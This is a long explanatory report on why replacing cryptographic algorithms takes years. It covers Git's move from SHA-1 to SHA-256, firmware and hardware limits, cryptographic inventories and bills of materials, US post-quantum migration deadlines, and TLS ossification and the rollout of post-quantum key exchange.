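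Replacing the signature on an archived contract with a new one proves only that somebody signed it recently. The archive's operator can instead sign the contract together with its old signature and the current date. This has to happen while the old algorithm is still secure, because afterwards nobody can tell a genuine old signature from a forged one.

A website normally stores only a hash of each password, and it can't calculate a new kind of hash without the password itself. It has to wait until the user next logs in to replace the old hash, but it can apply the new function on top of the old hash in the meantime.

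### Git and SHA-1

Most software developers use Git to track changes to their code. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005, the year researchers found the shortcut for SHA-1 collisions. He used SHA-1 to name everything Git stores, and the names don't include an algorithm identifier. SHA-1 is still Git's default more than twenty years later.

Git stores each file, directory and saved version of a project as an object. It calculates the object's name like this:

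name = SHA-1(type ‖ length ‖ zero byte ‖ content)

Git repositories that use SHA-1 name each file by a hash of its contents, written as 40 hexadecimal digits. A file that contains only the word "hello" and a line break, for example, always has a hash starting with ce013625. A directory object lists the hashes of the files in it. A commit, which records one version of the project, contains the hash of the main directory and the hash of the previous commit. Changing a file in an old commit would therefore change the hash of every later commit, so a developer who signs the latest commit in effect signs the whole history behind it.

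This makes SHA-1 unusually hard to replace. A new hash function gives every file a new name. Directories contain those names, so the contents of every directory and commit change too. Developers also copy commit names into bug reports, emails and other programs, where Git can't update them.

On 23 February 2017 a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. The attack, called SHAttered, took about 2^63 hash calculations instead of 2^80. The two PDFs didn't collide inside Git, because Git puts the type and length in front of the content before hashing it. But an attacker could have included those when computing the collision.

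Git's developers responded to the SHAttered attack within months. Since version 2.13, Git has used a hardened version of SHA-1 that checks for signs of the known attacks while it calculates a hash. Ordinary files keep their old names, so nobody had to convert anything. This stops SHAttered, but Git's transition plan warns that there may be no such remedy for a future attack.

In 2018 the developers picked SHA-256 as the replacement. They wanted a hash function that people could trust for at least ten years, with a 256-bit output and good implementations already available. They had also considered SHA-512/256, K12 and BLAKE2bp-256, among others.

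The plan lets each developer convert a local copy of a project without waiting for anyone else. The copy uses SHA-256 names but keeps a table that matches each one with the corresponding SHA-1 name. When the developer downloads changes from a server that still uses SHA-1, Git converts them in three steps:

1. It calculates the SHA-1 name of each object it has received.
2. It sorts the objects so that each one comes after all the objects it refers to.
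3. It replaces the SHA-1 names inside each object with SHA-256 names, calculates the object's own SHA-256 name, and adds the new pair of names to the table.

When uploading, Git uses the table to convert objects back to SHA-1 form, so the server doesn't have to support SHA-256. The method fails if some objects are missing, because Git can't convert a commit until it has new names for everything the commit refers to. The original design therefore doesn't support "shallow" copies, which leave out older history to save space.

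Git's transition plan lets a developer sign the SHA-1 form of a commit, the SHA-256 form or both. An old version of Git treats a commit with only the SHA-256 signature as unsigned. The plan doesn't strengthen signatures made before the change, which remain only as strong as SHA-1.

Git has been able to create SHA-256 repositories since version 2.29 in 2020, but the translation that would connect them to SHA-1 repositories has taken much longer. Git needs this translation because even a fairly small project can have hundreds or thousands of copies, and their owners won't all convert on the same day, as Corbet (2025) explains in *Git considers SHA-256, Rust, LLMs, and more*. Few developers want to write this kind of code, and according to Corbet, brian m. carlson has done almost all the SHA-256 work. In *When should we release Git 3.0?*, carlson (2025) estimated in September 2025 that the translation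 would take 200 to 400 patches, of which about 100 were done. Finishing on the original schedule could have meant writing 75 patches for each of the next four releases, which carlson called unrealistic without more contributors.

Websites that host Git projects also have to add support for SHA-256. Taylor Blau, another Git developer, pointed out in the same discussion that their databases may have columns for 40-character SHA-1 names. A SHA-256 name has 64 characters, and changing a column in a very large database can take a long time. Michal (2025) reported in that discussion that the hosting software Gitea accepted SHA-256 repositories but GitHub rejected them. Patrick Steinhardt worried that if Git waited for every host to be ready, nobody would feel any pressure and the change might never happen. He wanted the hosts to supply their schedules first so that Git could set a strict deadline.

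Git plans to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, but existing repositories can stay with SHA-1. On 2 December 2026, *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) reported the first preview of version 2.98, which its release notes describe as the third-to-last release before 3.0. At Git's usual pace of about four releases a year, the new default would arrive in 2027. Developers are still improving the SHA-1 code, and the latest Git for Windows offers faster versions of SHA-1 with collision detection.

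Chacon (2026), a co-founder of GitHub, argues in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake* that switching to SHA-256 will place a heavy burden on developers everywhere and bring almost no practical benefit. Chacon accepts that someone could produce a SHA-1 collision for a few tens of thousands of dollars. But the attacker has to create both files, persuade a project to accept the harmless one, and swap in the malicious one later. Replacing a file that somebody else wrote would take a second-preimage attack, which is far harder, and nobody has managed one against SHA-1.

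Chacon has a good point about the attack, since someone who has earned that much trust usually has easier ways to do damage. In 2024, a developer discovered a backdoor in the compression tool XZ. The person who hid it had spent about two years gaining the project's trust and didn't need a collision. The argument for waiting is weaker. The hardened SHA-1 catches only the kinds of attack its designers knew about, and Git's developers have already spent eight years moving to SHA-256. If they stopped now and somebody found a much better attack, they would have to finish in a hurry. Some users will have to move anyway, because NIST recommends moving away from SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030.

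### Algorithms in chips and firmware

A library is usually the easiest place to replace an algorithm. The operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine, is harder to change. Disk encryption runs there, and Barker and colleagues say that in many systems the choice of algorithms is fixed when the kernel is built. They recommend making the kernel's cryptographic parts replaceable, so that an administrator can add an algorithm without rebuilding the kernel. Small devices such as sensors and industrial controllers often have room for only a few algorithms and no way to load more. Their makers avoid allowing this partly because a change could affect the device's reliability or safety certification.

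Most chips' circuits can't be changed after they leave the factory. This protects the circuits from attackers, but it also means that fixing a design error or replacing an outdated algorithm requires a new chip. The exception is the field-programmable gate array, a chip whose owner can rearrange its circuits later. Ordinary processors are less of a problem because they can run new algorithms as software. But many have special instructions that speed up AES or SHA-256, so a replacement algorithm that lacks such instructions may run more slowly.

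An algorithm is harder to swap when a chip holds the private key. The SIM card in a phone, the security chip in a laptop and the hardware security modules in which companies keep their most important keys all perform the cryptography themselves, so the key never has to leave. A company that wants to sign with ML-DSA therefore needs a module that supports it, even if all its software is ready. Phone companies can send out new SIM cards, but if the chip is soldered in, the owner may need a new phone. Many devices also support only one length of RSA key, and Barker and colleagues note that the owner must replace such a device if that length becomes too short.

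The code that starts a device is often the hardest to change. When a device with secure boot starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it, until the operating system is running. The manufacturer can update the later programs but not the first one or its public key, the trust anchor. If an attacker learns to forge signatures under that key, the device will accept a malicious program at startup, and no software update can fix this. Barker and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the most conservative algorithms for parts that can't change, based on how long the device will be in use.

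A hash-based scheme is one conservative choice for signing firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, because it relies only on the strength of a hash function and doesn't need a new assumption about lattices. NIST approved two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020, and the NSA recommended them for software and firmware in 2022. They are awkward to use because each key can sign only a limited number of times and the signer must keep an exact count. If a manufacturer restores its signing computer from an old backup, the computer may use the same part of the key twice, which can allow an attacker to forge a signature. A programmer who uses a general "sign this" command gets no warning of this risk.

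A manufacturer can change the signature algorithm for updates if the code that checks them is itself replaceable. Suppose a payment terminal accepts updates with RSA signatures. The manufacturer can send one more RSA-signed update, containing the code for checking ML-DSA signatures and a new public key. From then on, the terminal requires ML-DSA. It also has to refuse older firmware, or an attacker could reinstall a version that still accepts RSA. The manufacturer has to do all this before anyone can forge RSA signatures, because the terminal would also accept a forged update. A terminal that stays in storage until then will miss the change and still accept RSA.

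Some manufacturers rule out updates on purpose. In 2024 researchers found a flaw in the elliptic-curve code inside the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in. Its maker, Yubico, doesn't allow firmware changes, to prevent attackers from making them. Yubico put different code in new keys, but owners of older ones could only accept the flaw or buy a replacement. The attack required special equipment and physical possession of the key, so many owners could reasonably keep using their old keys.

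Some systems are too important to switch off and too old to modify safely. For these, Barker and colleagues suggest a gateway, a separate machine between the old system and the network that wraps the system's traffic in modern encryption. The owner can then update the gateway without changing the old system. Data on the cable between the gateway and the old system still has only the old protection.

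## How does an organisation find out where it uses cryptography?

An organisation can replace a broken algorithm only in the places where it knows the algorithm is used. In *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a draft guide from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023) write that the owners of computer systems often don't know which parts contain cryptography or what it does there. To find out, an organisation compiles a cryptographic inventory, a record of the algorithms, keys and certificates it uses, where it uses them, and for what. Scanning tools can collect much of this information, but every kind of scan misses something, and people have to add facts that no scan can supply.

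### What to record

Suppose a delivery company runs the benefits portal from the earlier example, which sends employees' records to an insurer in encrypted files. Its drivers also carry handheld scanners that send customers' names and addresses to a depot. Both systems encrypt the data with AES and then encrypt the AES key with RSA. The company's inventory might describe the RSA part like this:

| | Benefits files | Handheld scanners |
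|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and key size | RSA, 2,048 bits | RSA, 2,048 bits |
| Purpose | Encrypts the AES key for each file | Encrypts the AES key for each day's deliveries |
| Location | Line 88 of the export program | Firmware of 4,000 scanners |
| Owner | HR systems team | Logistics department |
| Data must stay secret for | 10 years | 1 year |
| How to change it | Change a setting, once the insurer has updated its program | Buy new scanners |

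A plain list of algorithms would have one line for both systems, "RSA, 2,048 bits". If somebody broke RSA, the company would know it had a problem but not where to start.

The other rows help it decide what to do. The purpose determines whether ML-KEM or ML-DSA should replace RSA. The secrecy period affects how urgent the change is, and the last row largely determines how long it will take. Key size matters too, because an advance in factoring might break 2,048-bit keys years before 4,096-bit ones.

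### Scanning the network

A passive network scan analyses copies of the traffic that passes through a company's switches. It can detect which algorithms a client offers in its ClientHello and which ones the server chooses. In TLS 1.3 the server encrypts its certificate, so a passive scan doesn't reveal which algorithm was used to sign it.

An active scanner connects to each server as a browser would, completes the handshake and reads the certificate. It can also offer old algorithms one at a time to find out which ones the server still accepts. But it tests only the servers it can reach, and it can't detect what the organisation's clients support.

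Both kinds of scan miss cryptography applied to the data sent over a connection. When the portal sends an encrypted file to the insurer over TLS, a network scan can detect the TLS key exchange but not the RSA encryption in the file.

### Scanning source code

A source-code scanner searches programs for commands that use cryptography. In Java, for example, `Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")` selects AES in GCM mode. Some scanners only look for text like this. Others also follow values through the program, for instance to find a key length set in a different file.

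*Cryptoscope* (2025) describes a scanner that follows values through code. Its developers tested it on seven open-source Java projects in which they had identified 97 uses of cryptography. The scanner described 89 of them correctly (92%), missed or misreported some details of six, and overlooked two. The errors came mainly from gaps in how it followed values, though it also didn't analyse the libraries the projects depended on. The test may have been a little easy, because the developers began their own search with files that import Java's standard cryptographic packages, so the 97 might not include ciphers that programmers had written from scratch.

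Näther and Hirsch ran a broader test in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them* (2026). Their scanner, Crypsy, covers programs in Go and Ruby as well as settings files, keys and certificates. They prepared a collection of files with 197 known occurrences of cryptography. Crypsy found 130, or 66%, and 87% of the items it reported were correct. Much of the shortfall came from differences in counting, because the collection lists every command that uses a Ruby cipher, while Crypsy records the cipher once. With such differences excluded, Crypsy found 84%.

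Näther and Hirsch also compared Crypsy with an existing tool, CBOMkit, on 70 cryptographic calls in Go. CBOMkit found 38 and Crypsy found 62. Part of the gap arose because some of the libraries in the test are outside CBOMkit's documented coverage, but CBOMkit found only 36 of the 55 calls within that coverage. The comparison is less convincing because Crypsy's makers wrote the test.

They then ran Crypsy on ten services in actual use. It scanned 57,610 files in under six minutes and listed 370 cryptographic assets, including 52 that would have to move to post-quantum algorithms. It found everything that Näther and Hirsch had already listed by hand, but nobody knows how many other uses there were.

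Scanners also flag a lot that doesn't matter. *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) reports that only 298 (49.5%) of 602 findings from a scanner that matches text patterns were real uses of vulnerable cryptography in working software. Another 188 came from test code, and 110 were harmless in context, such as code that merely detects which algorithm something uses. The paper also gives the scanner's detection rate for real uses as 100%, but this follows from how the paper defines a miss. The study didn't include a search for uses that the patterns had failed to match.

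The previous section recommended reading an algorithm's name from a settings file instead of writing it into the program, but this can make the algorithm harder to find. Crypsy reliably finds an algorithm when its name appears in the call, but can't identify one whose name the program determines only while running. The company therefore has to scan the settings as well as the code and match the two.

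### Scanning finished programs

Companies rarely have the source code of software they buy, so they may have to examine the binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. *A Toolchain for Assisting Migration of Software Executables Towards Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) presents a tool, QED, that checks whether a binary uses vulnerable functions from a separate cryptographic library. QED can miss indirect calls to those functions, and it doesn't cover programs that contain their own copy of a library or whose makers wrote the cryptography themselves.

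Another method is to look for numbers that an algorithm can't work without. ML-KEM relies on a table of powers of 17, reduced modulo 3329, which begins 1, 1729, 2580, 3289. A software maker can strip out function names and rearrange the instructions, but the program still needs the table. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a tool that searches for the tables of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, including the rescaled versions that many programs store. The tool identified the algorithms in all 128 test binaries that contained them. On a working Linux system with 6,224 binaries, it found twelve programs with ML-KEM that nobody had catalogued and raised no false alarms.

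This tool finds the new algorithms, while a migration usually starts with a search for the old ones, so it is more useful later, when a customer wants to check a supplier's claim that a product now has ML-KEM. Finding the table doesn't show that the program uses ML-KEM by default, or that the supplier has removed RSA.

### Watching systems run and asking suppliers

Some computers can log the cryptography they perform. Newhouse and colleagues planned a test on an IBM mainframe in which the operator switches on usage tracking, runs a program, and gets a record of the algorithms and key lengths the program used. The record includes choices that the program makes only while running, but omits anything that doesn't run during the test, such as a program that produces tax forms once a year.

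For the rest, the company has to ask its suppliers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024) tells federal agencies that they may need to ask the makers of software with embedded cryptography which algorithms and key lengths it uses.

Suppliers don't always know where their own products use cryptography. Many use automated tools to produce a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, analysed popular tools of this kind and found that none covers all the ways a component can get into a program. If a tool overlooks a cryptographic library, the supplier can unknowingly give its customer an incomplete list.

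Combining the methods fills many of these gaps but creates duplicates. Newhouse and colleagues give the example of one tool that reports a server as "host.example.com:443" and another that omits the ":443". Unless somebody reconciles the names, the server appears twice in the inventory. The reports therefore need a common format.

### A bill of materials for cryptography

A cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) extends the software bill of materials to cover algorithms, keys, certificates and protocols. CycloneDX, an open standard for bills of materials, defines a machine-readable format for CBOMs. As Näther and Hirsch point out, the standard specifies how to describe cryptographic assets but not how to find them.

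Here is an invented CycloneDX entry for the delivery company's benefits files:

```
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "RSA-2048",
  "cryptoProperties": {
    "assetType": "algorithm",
    "algorithmProperties": {
      "primitive": "pke",
      "parameterSetIdentifier": "2048",
      "padding": "oaep",
      "cryptoFunctions": ["encrypt"],
      "classicalSecurityLevel": 112,
      "nistQuantumSecurityLevel": 0
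    }
  },
  "evidence": {
    "occurrences": [
      { "location": "benefits/InsurerExport.java", "line": 88 }
    ]
  },
  "properties": [
    { "name": "company:system", "value": "Benefits files" },
    { "name": "company:owner", "value": "HR systems team" },
    { "name": "company:secret-for-years", "value": "10" },
    { "name": "company:how-to-change",
      "value": "Setting, after insurer's update" }
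  ]
}
```

"Pke" stands for public-key encryption. The two security levels mean that the key has about 112 bits of strength against ordinary computers and meets none of NIST's levels for resisting quantum computers. A scanner can fill in most of the entry down to the line number. The company added the last four items itself, and somebody has to find that information and keep it up to date.

If a mathematician published a fast way to factor large numbers tomorrow, the company would need to know at once where it encrypts with RSA. With the entries from all its systems in one database, it could run a query like this:

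```
SELECT   system, location, owner, secret_for_years, how_to_change
FROM     inventory
WHERE    algorithm = 'RSA' AND function = 'encrypt'
ORDER BY secret_for_years DESC
```

The result would list the benefits files first and the scanners second, with the team to contact for each. If the attack worked only on shorter keys, the company could filter the results by key size. It should also guard the database, because an intruder could run the same query to choose a target.

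### Which system to change first

Few organisations can change everything at once. Many set priorities with an inequality named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, which Newhouse and colleagues describe as a common starting point:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the migration will take, and z is the number of years until an attacker can break the algorithm. The organisation will send its last data protected by the old algorithm y years from now, and that data must stay secret for another x years. If an attacker can break the algorithm before then, some of the data will be exposed.

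Suppose the delivery company expects a large quantum computer in nine years:

| | Benefits files | Handheld scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy time (x) | 10 years | 1 year |
| Migration time (y) | 2 years | 6 years |
| x + y | 12 years | 7 years |
| Time until the attack (z) | 9 years | 9 years |
| Result | Exposed by 3 years | 2 years to spare |

The company should start with the benefits files, even though replacing the scanners takes three times as long. Nine years from now, any file less than ten years old will still be sensitive. An attacker who has recorded the traffic could read the files from the past year and the two years of the migration. The company can no longer protect the past year's files, but migrating faster would expose fewer new ones.

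Nobody knows z, so it makes sense to try several values before putting anything off. If the estimate of nine years is right, the scanners can wait two years. If the quantum computer arrives in six years, they will miss the deadline by a year even if the company starts today.

For signatures that people check immediately, x is zero. The inequality also doesn't account for how much harm a leak would do. Newhouse and colleagues list other questions from the US Department of Homeland Security, such as whether a system supports critical infrastructure and which other systems it communicates with. RAND, a research organisation, applied Mosca's reasoning to 55 functions that the US government considers critical to the nation. It gave six high priority for help with migration, 15 medium and 34 low.

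If somebody breaks an algorithm without warning, z is zero and the inequality holds for every system that uses the algorithm, so the company has to prioritise them by likely harm instead.

### The US government's inventory

In November 2022, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, told the agencies in memo M-23-02 to list their most important systems whose cryptography a quantum computer could break. The agencies had to submit their first lists by May 2023 and update them every year.

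The memo listed nine items to collect about each system. CISA reported in 2024 that automated tools could collect only three: the algorithm with its purpose and key length, the software package and its maker, and the operating system. Agency staff had to enter the rest by hand, including how long the data needed protection. The nine items include a space for notes but nothing specifically about how to change the algorithm, so y is hard to estimate. CISA also couldn't confirm that the tools would find algorithms embedded in custom-made software.

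In July 2024 the US government estimated that moving its priority systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, in 2024 dollars. The government described the estimate as rough, and it excludes national security systems. It is based on agencies' inventories, so it probably omits the cost of any systems they missed.

The 2030 and 2031 deadlines for the most important systems come from the executive order of June 2026. Matishak and Martin also attribute a 2035 deadline to the order, but that date comes from OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo issued two days later. It divides the work into five phases:

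| Years | Main work |
|---|---|
| 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment and planning |
| 2027–2028 | Pilots and early migrations |
| 2028–2030 | Key establishment in priority systems |
| 2031 | Signatures in priority systems |
| By 2035 | Remaining systems, depending on risk and available products |

The new memo also covers more data. In 2022 OMB asked agencies to include systems whose data would still be sensitive in 2035, and the new memo changes that year to 2030. This adds, for example, a record from 2026 that must stay secret for six years. The government is now planning for quantum computers to break current encryption sooner, which is a smaller z in Mosca's terms.

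OMB wants agencies to feed the results of automated scans into a central cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM). Agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October 2026, but the White House gave CISA until March 2027 to publish the minimum contents of a CBOM. Agencies that start building one before CISA does so may have to add to it later.

The plans must also follow Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, which NIST completed in October. It identifies the standards vulnerable to quantum computers and the ones that should replace them. An agency can compare these lists with its inventory to find which replacement each system needs. In its 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035.

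There is little public evidence of how far agencies have got. OMB's memo says agencies have used their inventories to identify old systems that would be too difficult or expensive to migrate, and tells them to prioritise replacing or shutting down any that can't support post-quantum cryptography. It doesn't say how many systems they have found or migrated. More than three years after the first inventories were due, OMB still lists inventory work as part of the first phase.

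The slow start drew criticism in December 2026, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), a think-tank commentary, points out that the NSA's six steps begin with an inventory and would take months to years. Some steps have to wait for others, since an agency can't issue new certificates before it has set up the authorities that sign them. The commentary warns that if operators take "immediate" to mean finishing at once, they may install algorithms on equipment that can't handle them and cause outages.

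R Street Institute still considers the advice good, and adds that an agency that still had to be told in December 2026 to make an inventory had ignored both the executive order and OMB. An agency with an up-to-date inventory could go straight to the later steps, but it might have trouble buying what it needs. According to R Street Institute, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the government's security certification as of September.

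## Why does replacement take years when the protocol allows it?

An organisation with a complete inventory still depends on equipment it doesn't own. Its traffic passes through other people's firewalls and ends at other people's servers, and any of them can break a connection that uses something new. TLS has allowed the two sides to negotiate algorithms since the 1990s, yet large changes keep exposing machines that reject unfamiliar options instead of ignoring them. Engineers call it ossification when a protocol loses its ability to change because the equipment in use was built as if the protocol would stay the same.

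### TLS 1.3 and the rejected version number

Before TLS 1.3, the ClientHello contained the highest version the browser supported. The numbering continued from SSL 3.0, the protocol that TLS replaced, so TLS 1.0 was 3.1 and TLS 1.2 was 3.3. A server that didn't support the browser's version was supposed to reply with the highest one it did support. If a browser offered TLS 1.3, numbered 3.4, to a TLS 1.2 server, the server should have replied with 3.3 and the connection should have gone ahead.

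Some servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a newer TLS version than they knew, instead of replying with an older one. The slides *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance* date this fault to at least 2003. According to Sullivan in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, programmers keep making this mistake because nothing fails until browsers offer a version newer than the server knows. By then, the software may be running on thousands of servers.

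During the move to TLS 1.2, browser makers worked around faulty servers by retrying failed connections with an older protocol version. An attacker could cause such failures and push a modern browser and server back to SSL 3.0. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that made this workaround dangerous for much of the web. Firefox dropped the workaround in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

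By then, the designers of TLS 1.3 assumed that server makers had fixed the fault, but internet scans found that more than 3% of servers still failed when offered version 3.4. Browser makers didn't want the old workaround back, and without it their users would have lost access to those sites. David Benjamin, who works on Chrome, proposed that the browser keep sending the old number, 3.3, and list the versions it really supported in an extension, an optional field that servers skip if they don't recognise it. Most servers accepted this.

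In February 2017 the makers of Chrome and Firefox turned on a draft of TLS 1.3 for some users, and far more connections failed than they had expected. The problem this time was middleboxes, such as firewalls and filters, which inspect traffic between browser and server. Some users could reach every website over TLS 1.2 but none over TLS 1.3. The designers had removed several fields that no longer had a purpose, and some middleboxes blocked connections that lacked them.

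Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making the rest of the handshake look like TLS 1.2 as well. The designers put back an empty compression field, a session number, and a message announcing a change of cipher that the receiver throws away. Sullivan gives the share of successful connections before and after this change:

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, early draft | 97.8% | 96.1% | −1.7 points |
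| Chrome to Gmail, early draft | 98.3% | 92.3% | −6.0 points |
| Firefox, disguised version | 98.42% | 98.37% | −0.05 points |
| Chrome, disguised version | 98.6% | 98.8% | +0.2 points |

Some connections always fail for unrelated reasons, so the last column matters most. Estimates of the problem's size varied widely between companies, which had tested different users by different methods. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) put the extra failures at about 3.4% for Chrome, about 1.5% for Firefox and almost none for Facebook. The evidence that the disguise worked is better. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment*, also by Rescorla, reported no significant difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised version in a Firefox trial.

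A few products still broke. Benjamin (2017) reported in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* that the web pages for managing some Canon printers had stopped working. The printers' TLS library used the number 40 for an experimental extension, and TLS 1.3 used the same number for key shares. The designers of TLS 1.3 changed the key share number to 51 because few people ever update their printers.

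Some Cisco Firepower firewalls opened separate connections to the browser and the server, but wrongly copied the server's random value from one to the other. A TLS 1.3 server connected to such a firewall would put the "DOWNGRD" pattern in that value, and the browser would treat it as a sign of an attack. Google reported the fault to Cisco in December 2017. According to *Intent to Implement and Ship*, a 2018 notice from Chrome's developers, Cisco had still not released the fix.

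The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, about two years after its designers thought they had settled the version number. The IETF then counted more use of TLS 1.3 in its first five months than of TLS 1.2 in its first five years.

### Keeping extension points in use

Adam Langley, a cryptographer who worked on Chrome, compared the version field to a door hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door. He advised giving a protocol one mechanism for change and using it often.

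Browser makers now do this with a technique called GREASE. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, also known as RFC 8701, reserves 16 codes that will never mean anything, such as 0x0A0A and 0x1A1A. A browser picks one at random and adds it to a list in the ClientHello. Its list of key exchanges might look like this:

```
0x6A6A    meaningless
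0x11EC    X25519MLKEM768
0x001D    X25519
```

A correctly written server skips the first code and chooses from the other two. A faulty server breaks the connection, so its maker finds the fault during testing instead of ten years later. The browser shouldn't retry without the meaningless code, because the faulty server would then appear to work. Benjamin also recommends that browsers keep the code's position in the list fixed for a period such as one software release. If the position changed on every connection, a faulty server might fail only occasionally, and an automatic retry could hide the problem.

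Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (RFC 9170), argue that people can rely on an extension point, a place where a protocol permits new values, only if they use it. Email programs often receive unfamiliar header fields, so adding another one rarely causes trouble. By contrast, the TLS field for the website's name was designed to allow several types of name, but nobody ever standardised a type other than domain names. Software now handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another type.

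Thomson and Pauly regard GREASE as a partial remedy. It tests whether a server ignores an unknown code, but not whether the software could handle a real new feature. It also can't be used in the old version field, where a single number means "everything up to this version". If browsers had claimed a made-up version 3.9 and somebody later defined a real one, new servers would have treated those browsers as supporting it. Sullivan adds that GREASE targets servers and may not catch faults in middleboxes.

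GREASE seems to have helped with the post-quantum transition. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility*, describes scans by Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites. Only a handful of the servers behind its network refused a connection because the list contained a key exchange they didn't recognize. Ahmad credits GREASE with much of this, though there is no web without GREASE to compare against.

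### When the first message outgrew one packet

GREASE had prepared servers for unknown codes, but not for large messages. A network packet usually holds up to about 1,500 bytes. The hybrid key share takes up 1,216 bytes, and the rest of the ClientHello often pushes the total over the limit, so the message travels in two packets.

The protocol allows a message to be split across several packets, but this used to be so rare that many programmers never allowed for it. A faulty server treats the first packet as the whole message, fails to parse it and closes the connection. The repair is usually a small change that makes the server keep reading until it has the number of bytes given in the message's length field.

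Google found some of these faults years before ML-KEM existed. In 2021 it tried an earlier post-quantum hybrid in Chrome, first on websites with domain names beginning with "aa" and then on all those beginning with "a". Chromium's *CECPQ2* explains that the errors were varied and ambiguous, so an odd pattern in the affected addresses would help engineers recognise related bug reports. The trial uncovered faults in Fortigate firewalls and possibly in Palo Alto Networks devices. A faulty device in front of one website makes that site fail for everybody, and its operator has to act. When the device is in an office network, people in that office can't reach any site that uses the new algorithm, but nobody else is affected.

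The next attempt used Kyber, the draft version of ML-KEM. Google ran it for several months with 10% of users of Chrome's normal release, according to *Intent to Ship*, and turned it on for all desktop users with Chrome 124 in April 2024. Administrators could switch it off temporarily while their suppliers repaired middleboxes. Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* reports that the larger message made the median handshake 4% slower. Google held the change back on Android, where connections are often slower.

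Some repairs took a long time. Connections through Versa Networks firewalls failed when the two halves of a ClientHello arrived in the wrong order. The company released a fix in March 2025, eleven months after Chrome 124, and until then advised customers to turn off Kyber in the browser. Faults like this are hard to track down because they are intermittent. Ahmad describes a similar one that appeared only when the first packet was lost and resent. At some hosting companies, several machines with different software answer for the same website, so one attempt succeeds and the next fails.

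Split messages were a small part of the problem. In Cloudflare's scans, about 0.34% of servers failed when the ClientHello contained a post-quantum key share. Only 0.02% failed consistently because the message was split. Another 0.32% mishandled the retry in which a server asks for a different key share. The standard requires all TLS 1.3 software to support this retry, but browsers normally guess the right share, so it was another feature that had rarely been used.

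Cloudflare now avoids many of these retries by probing each customer server that supports TLS 1.3, recording which key exchanges it accepts, and beginning later connections with the most secure one (Cloudflare, *Automatic Key Exchange*, 2026).

Once browsers and servers were using post-quantum key exchange every day, changing it again was much easier. In September 2024, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would switch from Kyber to the final ML-KEM in version 131, which came out that November. Server operators could support both in the meantime. Chrome replaced its default post-quantum algorithm after about seven months. The change was unusually easy because everyone knew Kyber was temporary and a server that missed the change could still use X25519.

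### How much of the web has changed

By early December 2026, 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The share had passed half only in the last week of October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and was above 65% in April 2026.

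The figure is lower when bots are included. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives 57.3% of all requests to Cloudflare from July to September 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. All of these figures cover only traffic to Cloudflare, not the whole web.

They also cover only the connection between the browser and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often has to fetch the page from the website's own server over a separate connection. In September 2026, about 15% of those servers supported the hybrid, compared with roughly 70% of browser traffic. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) warns against subtracting one number from the other, because the server figure counts each server once, while the traffic figure gives busy websites more weight.

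Even so, the servers' lag is understandable. Together, a few browser makers and Cloudflare could upgrade most of the browser traffic without any work by website owners, but on the second connection, each owner or hosting company has to update its own server.

### Why signatures lag behind key exchange

All those connections still rely on traditional certificates to prove the website's identity. Engineers prioritized key exchange because attackers may be able to record traffic now and decrypt it later. Signatures are also harder to replace.

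When a browser and a server both adopt ML-KEM, the connections between them become safer at once, whatever others do. A new signature algorithm doesn't help in the same way, because browsers come with a list of trust anchors, usually called roots, which belong to certification authorities, and any of these authorities can normally issue a certificate for any website.

Suppose a browser trusts 100 roots. The authorities replace 99 of them with ML-DSA roots, but the last still uses an algorithm that an attacker can break. Even if a shop has an ML-DSA certificate, the attacker can forge another for the shop under the old root, and the browser will accept it. The shop's customers are therefore no safer than before the first root changed. Hurst (2026) points out in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that a client that trusts the replacement is still exposed as long as it also trusts the old root.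 Valsorda (2026) says in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is hard to fix for this reason, because it becomes secure only when no vulnerable root is left.

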